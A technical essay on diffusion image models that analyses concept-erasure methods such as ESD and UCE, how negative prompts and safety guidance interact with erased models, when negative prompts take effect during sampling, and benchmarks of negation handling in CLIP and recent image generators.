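Anyone who runs an open model at home can switch off safety guidance by deleting a few lines of code. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore put the subtraction into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the same kind of density ratio that Koulischer and colleagues later analysed, p(x) / p(word | x)^η, where η sets the strength. In terms of noise predictions, it trains the model so that

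new ε(word) ≈ ε(empty) − η · [ε(word) − ε(empty)]

Both predictions on the right-hand side come from a frozen copy of the original model. At the default strength of η = 1, the target is as far from the empty-text prediction as the original prediction for the word was, but in the opposite direction.

Training needs no external images. At each step, the copy being trained partly denoises an image, using the unwanted word as the prompt. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the word and once with no text, and these two predictions give the target. A small update then moves the trained copy's prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 steps, with one image per step.

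For "glasses", the target is (−0.4, −1). A user who asks the erased model for glasses gets 7.5 × (−0.4, −1) = (−3.0, −7.5), a strong push away from glasses. Putting the word in the main prompt now has the effect that putting it in the negative prompt used to have.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the model, and suits erasing styles tied to an artist's name. ESD-u retrains the other layers, which help draw a thing whether or not the prompt mentions it, and suits erasing nudity. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mainly affected prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

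Several later methods keep the same target. *Receler* (2023) trains a small added module towards it and leaves the original weights unchanged, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the same formula for ESD, one of its baselines. Other erasure methods map the concept to a replacement instead of aiming in the opposite direction. *All but One* (2023) describes two: a follow-up that attributed ESD's unstable training to the guidance term and mapped the erased concept to the empty prompt, and a method that maps it to a broader "anchor" concept.

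Papers sometimes blur this distinction. Shin and colleagues summarise ESD as minimising the difference between the model's predictions with the concept and with no text. That describes the empty-prompt target, but the formula in the ESD paper sets a target beyond the empty-prompt prediction, in the direction away from the concept. A user who never enters a negative prompt may not notice the difference, since both targets stop the concept's name from producing it in an image.

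### Edits without a subtraction

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a later method by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, replaces the matrices that turn text vectors into K and V in the cross-attention layers. As *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, the edit steers the output for unwanted concepts towards a chosen target and preserves the output for others. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the new matrices directly, without gradual training. The developer has to choose which concepts to preserve, and UCE's developers used ChatGPT to pick them, according to *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) starts with UCE, then derives new text vectors from the edited matrices and erases those too, in three rounds for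 inappropriate content.

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), by Park and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of images, one unsafe and one safe. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour the safe image in each pair, and a second term keeps its output close to the original model's. Shin and colleagues report that weakening this term makes the model safer but moves it further from the original.

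UCE has an explicit target for each erased text, so we can work out from the algebra what that text will do as a negative prompt. We can't do this for DUO, because its training rewards safe pictures without fixing what the model should predict for the word "nudity" afterwards.

### A negative prompt on an erased model

Many people type "nudity" into the negative prompt out of habit, including on models whose developers have already erased that concept. The predictions below are deductions from the formulas, not published findings.

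If training has made the model predict the same noise for the erased word as for an empty prompt, putting the word in the negative box has no effect, because the formula subtracts the same unconditional prediction as when the box is blank. In the portrait example, the result is (7.5, 1.5), the same as plain guidance, and the slight lean towards glasses remains.

With ESD's target, the word does harm. The erased prediction for "glasses" is (−0.4, −1), so the negative prompt gives

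(−0.4, −1) + 7.5 × [(1, 0.2) − (−0.4, −1)] = (−0.4, −1) + (10.5, 9.0) = (10.1, 8.0)

The glasses component is more than five times what it would have been with the negative prompt box empty. The developer's training reversed the word's direction, and the user's subtraction, with a weight of 6.5, reversed it again. Raising the guidance scale or strengthening the erasure increases the push towards glasses. At η = 3, the result is (15.3, 21.0).

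An anchor concept leads to a different mistake. Suppose a developer has mapped "Van Gogh" to "painting", and a user asks for a painting of a harbour with "Van Gogh" as the negative prompt. The model then subtracts its prediction for "painting", and the user may get something closer to a photograph.

These forecasts assume that training reached its target exactly, but 1,000 small updates probably didn't reach it. The table shows what happens if the prediction for "glasses" moved only part of the way from its old value to ESD's target.

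| Distance covered | Prediction for "glasses" | With "glasses" as negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 1) | (4.9, −5.0) |
| A quarter | (0.2, 0.5) | (6.2, −1.75) |
| Half | (0, 0) | (7.5, 1.5) |
| Three quarters | (−0.2, −0.5) | (8.8, 4.75) |
| All | (−0.4, −1) | (10.1, 8.0) |

So the same method can produce a model on which the negative prompt still works, does nothing or backfires, depending on how far training got. A user cannot know which to expect.

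The forecasts also assume that every other prediction stays the same, but ESD's objective doesn't enforce this. The prediction for "portrait of a woman" may also come to point away from glasses. If its glasses component changed from 0.2 to −0.2, the result would be (10.1, 5.0), which is still a strong push towards glasses. The component would have to fall to about −0.87 to cancel the push completely. The assumption is especially doubtful for ESD-u, which retrains layers that act on every prompt.

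A third assumption is that ESD's training has the same effect on all latents, the half-finished images the model works on. ESD trains on latents that the model produces for the erased word, while a negative prompt acts on latents for whatever the user asked for. Training may have reversed the prediction for "glasses" on the first kind and changed it much less on the second. Even a strong push towards glasses may not produce any if the remaining layers can no longer draw them.

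Safety guidance has a similar problem on an erased model because it also relies on the network's prediction for the harmful text. If that prediction matches the one for the empty prompt, γ is zero. If it points the opposite way, the one-sided threshold blocks the push for some numbers in the latent and reverses it for others. Shin and colleagues measured small and sometimes negative gains when they added Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE to DUO models. They give a simpler explanation, that erased models no longer respond to explicit negative prompts.

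### Two texts in one slot

Schramowski and colleagues considered using the harmful list as the negative prompt but rejected this, partly because users rely on negative prompts and would lose them. They added a separate prediction instead, which was supposed to keep the harmful list apart from the user's negative prompt. In an interview with one of the researchers, the conference magazine CVPR Daily describes the method as "disentangling the safety guidance and image generation".

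Whether it does so depends on where the software puts the user's text. *Safe Stable Diffusion*, Hugging Face's documentation for the published version, describes a pipeline that accepts a negative prompt and is based on the ordinary Stable Diffusion code. *diffusers 源码解析(五十)*, an annotated copy of a related pipeline's code, shows the library's usual arrangement, in which the negative prompt's vectors go in front of the prompt's, replacing the vectors for the empty text. The safety pipeline probably does the same, and the rest of this argument assumes it does.

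The user's text then replaces the empty one everywhere in the formula, including inside the safety term:

guided prediction = ε(user) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(user) − μ · (ε(harmful) − ε(user))]

The method now measures the harmful direction from the user's negative prompt. If the negative prompt is the same as the safety text, the last bracket and the momentum are zero at every step. Only an ordinary negative prompt remains, so guidance collapse becomes possible again. For the near-collapse prompt in the last section, (0.46, 0.92), Safe Latent Diffusion at Max without momentum gives (0.45, −0.6), a weak push away from glasses. If the user also enters "glasses" as the negative prompt, the result is (0.85, 0.4), a push towards glasses.

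An exact match is unlikely in practice. The default safety text, as Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives it, begins "an image showing hate, harassment, violence" and continues through the whole list, while a user would probably type one or two words. But the formula has a stranger consequence that doesn't require any match. Wherever μ is 1, the user's text cancels inside the brackets:

guided prediction = ε(user) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(harmful)]

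A negative prompt normally has a weight of −6.5 at a guidance scale of 7.5, but here its weight is +1, so the image moves slightly towards it. At the Max setting, this applies to almost every number in the latent. A user who types "blurry" to get a sharp picture would lose the benefit of the negative prompt and might get a slightly blurrier picture, even though "blurry" has nothing to do with the harmful list. If momentum has doubled the safety term, the weight on "blurry" rises to +8.5, which is higher than the prompt's own weight of 7.5. That is an extreme case, because real predictions change from step to step and the safety term seldom pushes in one direction for long.

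The milder configurations should interfere less with the user's negative prompt. It works normally during the warm-up, and afterwards it still works for every number where the threshold turns the safety term off.

### What an experiment should find

These deductions lead to predictions that anyone with open weights can check, by generating each image twice from the same seed and changing one thing:

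1. On a model whose erased word predicts the same noise as an empty prompt, entering that word as a negative prompt should leave the image almost unchanged. The original model should show a clear difference.
2. On a fully trained ESD model, the negative prompt should make the erased thing more common, and more so at higher guidance scales. Checkpoints saved during training should pass from a negative prompt that works, through one that does nothing, to one that backfires. If the thing never comes back at any scale, then either the reversal doesn't carry over to other prompts or the model can no longer draw it.
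3. A synonym that the training barely affected should still work in the negative box after the erased word has stopped working.
4. If an erasure method maps a concept to an anchor, using the concept as a negative prompt should weaken the anchor in the image.
5. With Safe Latent Diffusion at Max, harmless negative prompts such as "blurry" should lose their effect or reverse it, and should work again when the safety measure is off. If they work equally well in both cases, the software doesn't share the slot.

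Comparing noise predictions tests the second forecast more directly than comparing finished pictures. For the same latent, a researcher can compute ε(word) − ε(empty) in the original and the erased model and measure the angle between the two results. A small angle means the negative prompt still pushes away from the concept, while an angle near 180 degrees means it pushes towards it. If the erased model's difference is close to zero, the angle is meaningless and the negative prompt has almost no effect.

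## Experiments inside the network on when negative prompts take effect

How well a negative prompt works also depends on when it affects the right part of the image. In 2024, Ban and colleagues recorded what happens inside Stable Diffusion 2 at each of 30 steps. The negative prompt usually settled on its target several steps later than the main prompt did. In some runs, switching the negative prompt off early caused the object it named to appear.

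### Following a word from step to step

Ban and colleagues resized the cross-attention weights from different layers to a common grid and averaged them to get a heat map for each word. An earlier technique, DAAM, also averages over all the steps, but Ban and colleagues kept the steps separate to see when each map changed.

With the prompt "Professional office woman wearing glasses", the map for "glasses" settled on the woman's head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was moved to the negative prompt, the map took until the eighth step to settle there. Similarly, when "rusty" was a negative prompt, its map settled on a coin only after the coin had formed.

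They attribute the delay to the network processing the positive and negative prompts separately. "Glasses" contains nothing about a woman in an office, so its attention map can't highlight her face until the latent contains one.

To put a number on this, they compared the negative word with the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "glasses" with "woman":

strength ratio = Σ ‖map of the negative word‖ / Σ ‖map of the related word‖

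Each sum runs over the layers, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratio was averaged over ten seeds, using ten prompt pairs.

For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked at the fifth step and then fell. Ban and colleagues interpret the early steps as the negative prompt starting to form its own object in the middle of the picture, regardless of the main prompt. By the peak it follows the picture's layout, and afterwards the object fades, so the word has less to respond to. For adjectives such as "ugly", the ratio began below 1, rose between the fifth and tenth steps and then levelled off. Correcting an ugly face still leaves a face for the adjective to apply to.

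This account is plausible, but a change in the other word's map can also produce a peak in the ratio. If the map for "woman" gets stronger after the fifth step, the ratio falls even if the map for "glasses" stays the same. Attention weights also show where a word contributes without showing what it adds.

### Cancelling an object where it forms

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by neutralisation. The negative prompt's prediction contains the same object in the same place as the main prompt's prediction, so subtracting one from the other cancels the object.

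An example with invented figures shows why location matters. Suppose the prompt "Office wall above a wooden desk" gives a component of 0.9 towards a potted plant in the lower right corner. If the negative prompt "Potted plant" has a component of 1.0 in that corner, then at a guidance scale of 7.5 the result is 7.5 × 0.9 − 6.5 × 1.0 = 0.25, and almost nothing remains of the plant. If the negative prompt's plant is in the middle of the picture instead, the corner keeps its full 6.75, so the plant stays, and the middle gets −6.5, which disturbs a blank piece of wall.

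The paper shows two runs with this pair of prompts. In the successful one, the attention map for the negative prompt reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In the failed one, it didn't reach the lower right corner until step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only fine details changed. Two runs of a living room with "Couch" as the negative prompt showed the same contrast. Four runs can't establish how often early attention is followed by removal, and they don't show that it causes removal, since a plant that is easy to locate early may also be easy to remove for some other reason.

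### When a short push adds the object

In another test, Ban and colleagues generated an image without a negative prompt, then repeated the run with one active for only the first step, the first two steps, and so on. The prompt "Professional office woman" produced a woman without glasses when the negative prompt was empty. With "Glasses" as the negative prompt for the first three steps, the finished picture had glasses. When they kept the negative prompt on for longer, the glasses disappeared. The prompt "A couple walking along the riverside in Paris" followed the same pattern with "Eiffel Tower" as the negative prompt. They call this reverse activation.

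They explain this with an energy landscape, in which likely images lie in valleys and unlikely ones on hills. A plain sky is in one valley and a sky with a clear Eiffel Tower is in another. A blurred half-tower lies on the ridge between them, because training photographs seldom contain one. A prompt that only mentions Paris pushes too weakly to cross the ridge, so the sky stays empty.

When a negative prompt subtracts a tower from an empty sky, it leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding a tower would. According to Ban and colleagues, the mark resembles a partly formed tower, so the network's prediction for the main prompt shifts toward one, which they call the inducing effect. The negative prompt suppresses the tower while it is active. Once it stops, the shift continues for a few steps, which they call the momentum effect, and a tower appears in the image.

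To test the inducing effect, they ran five prompt pairs with ten seeds each, once with the negative prompt and once with an empty one. In the run with the empty one, they still calculated the prediction for the negative prompt but didn't use it. They then measured how far the main prompt's prediction extends along the negative prompt's prediction:

projection = ε(prompt) · ε(negative) / ‖ε(negative)‖

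The projection was larger in the runs that used the negative prompt, and they take this as confirmation.

The measurement is less specific than it sounds. Every noise prediction is mainly an estimate of the noise in the current latent, whatever the text, so two predictions for the same latent are nearly identical. The direction of ε(negative) is therefore mostly the direction of that noise and only slightly that of a tower. A larger projection could mean that the main prompt's prediction leans towards the tower, but it could also mean that the predictions have become longer or more alike in general. Projecting onto ε(negative) − ε(empty) would isolate the part that comes from the word. (The two-axis example with the portrait hides this problem because it sets the empty prediction to zero.)

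The evidence for momentum has a similar weakness. Ban and colleagues compared the noise predictions at consecutive steps and found a cosine similarity of up to 99.5 per cent over the first 25 steps. But the latent changes only a little between steps, so its estimated noise should hardly change, with or without a negative prompt. The network also has no memory between steps, so any lasting bias towards the tower must be carried by the latent or by a sampler that reuses earlier predictions. Showing that the bias persists would require switching off the negative prompt and then tracking the tower's share of the prediction. This effect is unrelated to the momentum setting in Safe Latent Diffusion, which a developer adds on purpose.

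The landscape is also a simplification because it is fixed, while the diffusion process changes over time. At the first few steps the latent is mostly noise, and adding noise to a set of images smooths out the hills between them. A ridge that separates two kinds of finished photograph may hardly exist at the third step, when the reversal begins. Koulischer and colleagues give this change over time as one reason why a negative prompt of constant strength can fail.

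The objects may simply be appearing by chance. Many pictures of office workers include glasses, and many pictures of the Paris riverside include the Eiffel Tower. Any disturbance in the first three steps changes the layout, and some of the new layouts will contain the object. Koulischer and colleagues found that unrelated negative prompts changed images nearly as much as related ones did. A fair test would therefore compare no negative prompt, "Glasses" for three steps, and an unrelated word for three steps, using several hundred seeds. If glasses appear as often with the unrelated word as with "Glasses", the reversal has little to do with what the negative prompt names.

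The two examples show that stopping a negative prompt early can leave an object in the picture that would otherwise be absent, but not how common this is. The explanation is still a hypothesis.

### The steps that matter most

The evidence on timing is stronger, because Ban and colleagues varied the timing themselves. For several prompt pairs, they started the negative prompt at different steps and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. That number followed a U-shaped curve, with the minimum at a start around step 5. For one pair, a negative prompt that started at the first step needed about ten steps, while one that started at the sixth needed about four. A negative prompt that started after about step 11 failed to remove the object however many steps it ran, probably because the object's shape was already fixed.

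In both of those runs, the negative prompt took full effect around step 9 or 10. Starting five steps earlier made almost no difference, as the delayed attention maps would suggest. The result also fits reverse activation, since a negative prompt applied only from step 1 to step 3 ends before the useful period begins.

They then tested a negative prompt that is active only from step 5 to step 15. They took 1,000 captions from each of six public datasets, generated images with five seeds per caption, and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, list the objects in them. They then generated the images again with a listed object as the negative prompt, and both GPT-4V and people judged whether the object was gone. The last column shows how often the judges found that limiting the negative prompt to those steps kept the image closer to the original.

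| Judge | Removed, all 30 steps | Removed, steps 5 to 15 | Shorter version closer to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.5% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| People | 80.4% | 65.1% | 88.5% |

The preprint's caption almost certainly swaps the two removal columns, which makes the shorter version look better at removal. The same table gives the shorter version's removal rate as a fraction of the ordinary one's, about 85 per cent according to GPT-4V and 81 per cent according to people. In every row, this fraction fits only if the higher removal rate belongs to the ordinary negative prompt. The text also describes the shorter version as slightly less effective. The exact rates are worth checking in the conference version, *When and How Do Negative Prompts Take Effect?* (2024), because this correction rests on the preprint's arithmetic alone.

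On this reading, human judges found that an ordinary negative prompt left the object in place in about a fifth of cases, while GPT-4V put the figure at over a third. Limiting the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15 lowered the removal rate by 9 or 15 percentage points, depending on the judge, but usually preserved more of the picture. The results differ as much between judges as between methods, so a removal rate means little unless we know who or what judged the images.

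### The same words with another seed

In the potted-plant runs, the same prompt and negative prompt worked with one seed and failed with another. The seed influences where and how soon an object begins to form. A negative prompt can cancel the object if it settles on that location by step 5, but mostly can't if it settles there at step 8.

Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) give another example in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*. For the prompt "an airplane standing on the runway", the obvious negative prompt, "flying", improved the image with one seed and failed with another. They conclude that a good negative prompt depends on both the main prompt and the seed, so wording that helps with one image may not help with the next.

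If Ban and colleagues are right, an attention map from the first third of the run should predict whether the negative prompt will remove the object, even though the outcome looks random to the user. Testing this on a few thousand images would show how much of the variation in outcomes the maps account for.

### Opposites that people wouldn't choose

Some prompts have no obvious opposite. For "a cat and a dog", Desai and Vasconcelos describe trying several negative prompts before noticing that the model kept producing brown objects. The words "brown" and "ugly" helped.

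They looked for a better method by asking which negative prompt would have a noise prediction as far as possible from the main prompt's. Among all predictions of the same length, the farthest is the exact reverse, −ε(prompt). No real text would produce it, since every prediction mostly estimates the same noise. They therefore reverse only the part that the prompt contributes:

guided prediction = ε(empty) + s · [ε(empty) − ε(prompt)]

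Anyone can do diffusion-negative sampling in a program with a negative prompt box by leaving the main box empty and typing the prompt into the negative one. The result is a picture that fits the prompt as badly as possible while still looking like an image. The prompt "woman in black dress on the red carpet wearing a ring on the finger" produced a house with a garden, and "handshake" produced a woman in a white gown.

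The next step is to describe that picture and use the description as the negative prompt. For the woman on the red carpet, the negative prompt was "a white home with a garage and grass in the front yard". Few people would think of this prompt, but the hands and the ring came out better with it.

Desai and Vasconcelos tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 41 steps, using a captioning model to write the descriptions. Paid raters compared the resulting images with those from the plain prompt. For prompts that combine two animals or objects, they judged the image made with the captions more correct in 64 per cent of comparisons and the plain one in 19 per cent. In separate votes on pictures of hands, they chose the most correct of three images, made with the plain prompt alone, with the captions, or with another kind of negative prompt. The table gives each type's share of the votes, and the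 remaining votes were for no clear winner.

| Other negative prompt | Plain image | Other negative prompt | Caption of the model's opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites written by GPT-3.5 | 6% | 17% | 65% |
| Random famous quotations | 20% | 18% | 60% |
| List collected by users | 20% | 16% | 48% |

Opposites in the ordinary sense did better than no negative prompt but far worse than the captions. The users' list did no better than no negative prompt on this question, although raters more often found its images more realistic. On pictures of people, the list came much closer to the captions, with 28 per cent against 32 per cent.

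Desai and Vasconcelos interpret the results as evidence of a gap between how people and the model represent the opposite of a concept. The results show that intuition is a poor guide to choosing a negative prompt, but "opposite" here means only a direction in the noise prediction. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns that nobody could caption properly, and there is no independent way to check whether a picture is the right opposite. The test also measures whether the main subject improved, and someone who wants a particular object removed still has to name it.

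A fully trained ESD model also follows this formula at the default strength when a user asks for the erased word. Such a request should therefore produce the same sort of picture as diffusion-negative sampling, perhaps a house with a lawn, though Desai and Vasconcelos don't discuss this. The developer wouldn't have chosen the house, and the user would have no way to connect it with the request.

### Newer and altered models

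These measurements come from models released in 2022. In newer transformer models, the vectors for "glasses" can change as the picture forms. That might shorten the delay or shift the peak, but U-Net results can't show which.

Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence from Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*. They wanted to generate unfamiliar things, such as a new type of pet. At each step, a model that answers questions about images identifies what is in an estimate of the finished picture. The method adds each answer, such as "cat", to the negative prompt, which grows through the run.

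Golan and colleagues then reused a completed list from the first step onwards with the same seed, and the pictures were less creative even though the words were the same. Reusing a list built with another seed also gave worse results than building a new one. This suggests that timing and seed still matter in a transformer model, but the scores measure novelty and whether the object still fits its category, not removal. The comparison also doesn't isolate timing, because a completed list puts more words into the early steps than a growing one does.

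Models that finish in very few steps need a different approach, since a four-step model ends before an effect that starts at the fifth step could appear. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) reverse the sign of the attention values that come from the negative prompt, and they report that this works in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. In the cross-attention formula, this puts a minus sign on some rows of V, so the weighted average can subtract a word's contribution even though the weights stay positive. The positive and negative prompts then interact inside the network at every step, instead of only after it has produced two predictions, so there is no reason to expect the same delay.

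Concept erasure could also change when negative prompts take effect, and heat maps alone might not show this. Unified Concept Editing alters both K, which affects where a word's attention falls, and V, which carries the word's content. An edit to V can remove that content without changing the map, so attention for "glasses" could still settle on a face at the eighth step while the word contributes nothing to the subtraction. Repeating these experiments on an erased model would therefore require recording the noise predictions as well as the maps.

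### Safety guidance that starts late or stops early

Safety guidance also subtracts a noise prediction, so it depends on timing in the same way. If the limit at step 11 of 30 carries over, guidance that starts later can alter an object's details but can't remove it. Safe Latent Diffusion's Weak setting, which has a 15-step warm-up, would then start too late to remove an object in a 30-step run. In a 50-step run, the warm-up ends 30 per cent of the way through, before the equivalent of step 11 of 30 (37 per cent). A user who lowers the number of steps to save time could therefore weaken the safety measure without knowing it. The comparison is rough, since samplers space noise levels differently. Covering a naked figure may also be more like changing an adjective than deleting a noun, and adjectives kept their influence for longer.

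However, if reverse activation is a real effect and not chance, safety guidance that stops after only three steps could produce the content it was supposed to prevent. The risk would be highest with a fixed schedule and lower with Dynamic Negative Guidance, because the latter can strengthen the guidance again if the content starts to appear.

The user's own negative prompt could be affected in the same way. If Safe Latent Diffusion shares a slot with it, as the last section assumed, the negative prompt works normally during the warm-up and then cancels out wherever the safety term is fully on. At the Strong setting, the warm-up lasts seven steps, which in a 50-step run is about the same share as the first four steps of 30. In those parts of the latent, "glasses" would be active only at the start, the same schedule that produced glasses on the office worker. Running that prompt over many seeds,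 with the safety measure on and off, would show whether the measure makes glasses more common.

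## Benchmarks of whether naming an unwanted thing removes it

Benchmarks score finished pictures from hundreds or thousands of prompts. Benchmarks from 2026 show that writing "a desk without a lamp" in the main prompt seldom keeps the lamp out, and can make one more likely than if the prompt hadn't mentioned lamps. Putting "lamp" in the negative prompt works much more often, but it tends to damage the rest of the picture.

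### Why "no" counts for so little in CLIP

Captions describe what a photograph shows. *Know "No" Better* (2025) counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. Only about 0.7 per cent of the captions contained one, and the negation often had nothing to do with the picture.

At that rate, a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size OpenAI used for CLIP, would contain about 230 captions with a negation. The encoder learns little even from these. Having "a sofa with no dog" and "a sofa with a dog" in the same batch, each with a matching picture, would help it learn what "no" does, but *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this rarely happens. An encoder can therefore do well in training while treating a caption as a bag of words, ignoring how the words relate to one another.

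*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models handle negation using NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model picks the correct description of an image from four options, such as "This image includes A" or "This image does not include B", so guessing would score 25 per cent. OpenAI's original CLIP did best among the CLIP-type models, scoring 39 per cent on one collection of everyday photographs, and most of the others scored close to chance.

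On another collection, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct answer was a plain statement, but only 3 per cent when it was a negated one. Random guessing would score higher than that, so something must be making CLIP favour the wrong options. Given a photograph of a dog, a model that ignores the word "not" will prefer "This image does not include a dog" to "This image does not include a cat". Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake. Enlarging the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't help.

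CLIP can detect negation to some extent, though. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) reports 69 per cent accuracy on a test that pairs captions such as "There are tennis players" with "There are no tennis players", where guessing would give 50 per cent. These two captions name the same objects and differ only in the word "no". NegBench's captions also differ in the objects they name, and those differences usually affect CLIP's choice more than the weak signal from negation does.

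These tests use CLIP's single vector for a whole text, while Stable Diffusion gives its image network a vector for every position in the text. Because one of those positions holds the word "no", the network might receive more information about it than NegBench measures. A low NegBench score therefore suggests that an image generator will probably fail too, but doesn't prove it.

CLIP's weakness with negation may help users who type "no glasses" into the negative prompt. Taken literally, this should push the image towards glasses, because it means avoiding their absence. But if CLIP gives "no glasses" nearly the same vectors as "glasses", the negative prompt still removes the glasses.

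### Whether a better text encoder helps

One remedy is to add training captions that mention what is absent from an image. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) generates them during training by combining a caption with an unrelated object, as in "There is a dog playing a ball, but not a boy around." *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data is only part of the problem and that how these models compare images with text must also change.

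The fixes that Alhamoud and colleagues tried support both views. Further training on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy from 39 to 47 per cent. The same amount of training on the original captions lowered it to 35 per cent, so the gain came from the negations. When they also trained the model on multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose to 54 per cent, but the model still got nearly half of the questions wrong. It also became somewhat worse at finding images from ordinary captions than it was after training on the captions with negations alone.

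NegBench gives some reason to expect T5 and the language models in newer image generators to handle negation better than CLIP. A text-only encoder clearly separated captions of the form "X" from "not X", whereas CLIP's vectors for them overlapped. But the image network also has to learn that this difference means leaving something out, and its training captions seldom mention anything absent.

Language models also struggle with negation. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how recoverable a concept is from a model's internal vectors. After an instruction to suppress the concept, it was less recoverable than after a plain mention, but far more recoverable than when the text didn't contain it. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions about images. Negating the questions lowered performance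 substantially. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose, so a moderately larger language model could handle negation worse than a small one.

Complete image generators with these encoders also fail. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) tested FLUX.1-schnell, a fast image generator, with T5 as its text encoder. They added phrases such as "without a pink elephant" to 512 everyday captions and used a CLIP-based classifier to estimate how often the animal appeared in the pictures. The generator still tended to draw things the prompt had excluded.

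### Paired prompts for the same object

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) introduces T2I-NSI, a benchmark that tests negation in the main prompt rather than in the negative prompt box. Language models wrote its 759,869 pairs of prompts, which cover 5,082 objects. In each pair, one prompt asks for something and the other negates it, as in "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road".

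The negation is an opposite ("dirty" for "clean"), a prefix or suffix ("unlit"), or a separate word ("no streetlights"). It can apply to a single object, an attribute, a relation such as "on the table", or a more complicated combination.

Three automated probes then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the thing is in each picture. One is CLIP, another is a model that answers questions about images (InstructBLIP), and the third is an object detector (GroundingDINO). The benchmark takes the median of their scores. Since the probes may also misread negation, it always asks them about the positive version. For the prompt "an unlit lamp", it asks how well the picture matches "lit lamp". The sensitivity index is

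index = R(asked for) − R(negated)

where R is the median score for the picture from each prompt. If the score is 0.9 when the prompt asks for a lamp and 0.1 when the prompt negates it, the index is 0.8. An ideal generator would score 1.

An index near zero is ambiguous, because the model may have drawn the lamp both times or neither time. So Gautam and colleagues also give each pair one of six labels, counting scores of 0.7 or more as high and 0.3 or less as low.

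| Label | Score when asked for | Score when negated |
|---|---|---|
| Success | High | Low |
| Always present | High | High |
| Partly suppressed | High | In between |
| Always absent | Low | Low |
| Inverse | Low | High |
| Weakly rendered | Below 0.7, and no other label fits | Any |

They ran about 152,000 prompt pairs on each of three open models, using the same seed for both prompts in a pair. Closed services were slower and more expensive to test, so their samples are much smaller.

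| Generator | Pairs | Index | Success | Always present | Partly suppressed | Weakly rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 151,970 | 0.038 | 0.3% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 | 0.1% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 151,970 | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 | 1.6% | 11.4% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 71.4% |
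| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 | 0% | 19.3% | 13.2% | 67.5% |

The index is close to zero for every generator. Inversion, where the thing appears only when the prompt negates it, almost never occurs. The three open models together produced five cases in about 456,000 pairs, and the share for the closed models also rounds to zero.

GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image did better than the open models, even when all of them received the same prompts. On those prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the open models averaged 0.027. The benchmark results don't reveal the cause, which may be a better image model or other software that rewrites "a desk without a lamp" as "a bare desk" before the image model receives it. Midjourney, which was tested only on separate negation words, did no better than the open models.

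All three open models handled negation best when it was expressed as an opposite, probably because a word like "dirty" describes something the model can draw. When negation was expressed with a separate word such as "no", Qwen-Image scored only 0.011, the lowest of the three, although it encodes prompts with a full language model. This is fairly strong evidence that a better encoder alone isn't enough for a model to handle negation.

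### What people saw in the same pictures

Nine people judged 600 of these picture pairs from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image without seeing the prompts. They agreed that inversion was rare, finding it in three pairs. But their ratings put 60 per cent of the pairs in the "always present" category, compared with 13 to 16 per cent from the probes for those two models in the full run. Most of the difference comes from pairs that the probes had classified as weakly rendered or partly suppressed. The human ratings also gave a higher success rate than the probes for the same pictures, 6.2 per cent against 0.5 per cent.

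The probes therefore understate both how often the unwanted thing persists and how often the negation works. Gautam and colleagues also report that people still saw the thing in 87 per cent of the negated pictures, and the probes detected it in 85 per cent. That close match depends on a cutoff of 0.5, which they chose after inspecting the results. With the original cutoff of 0.3, the two figures differ much more.

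The scoring method, which takes the median of three probes, explains part of this. CLIP's scores mostly lie between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture shows, so the median can reach 0.7 or fall to 0.3 only if the detector and the question-answering probe both do. If the question-answering score for a lamp drops from 0.95 to 0.05 while CLIP stays at 0.6 and the detector at 0.75, the median falls only from 0.75 to 0.6. The index is then 0.15, even though the lamp may be completely gone. A median of three tends to discard a change in only one score, and in the actual data most of the change came from the question-answering probe.

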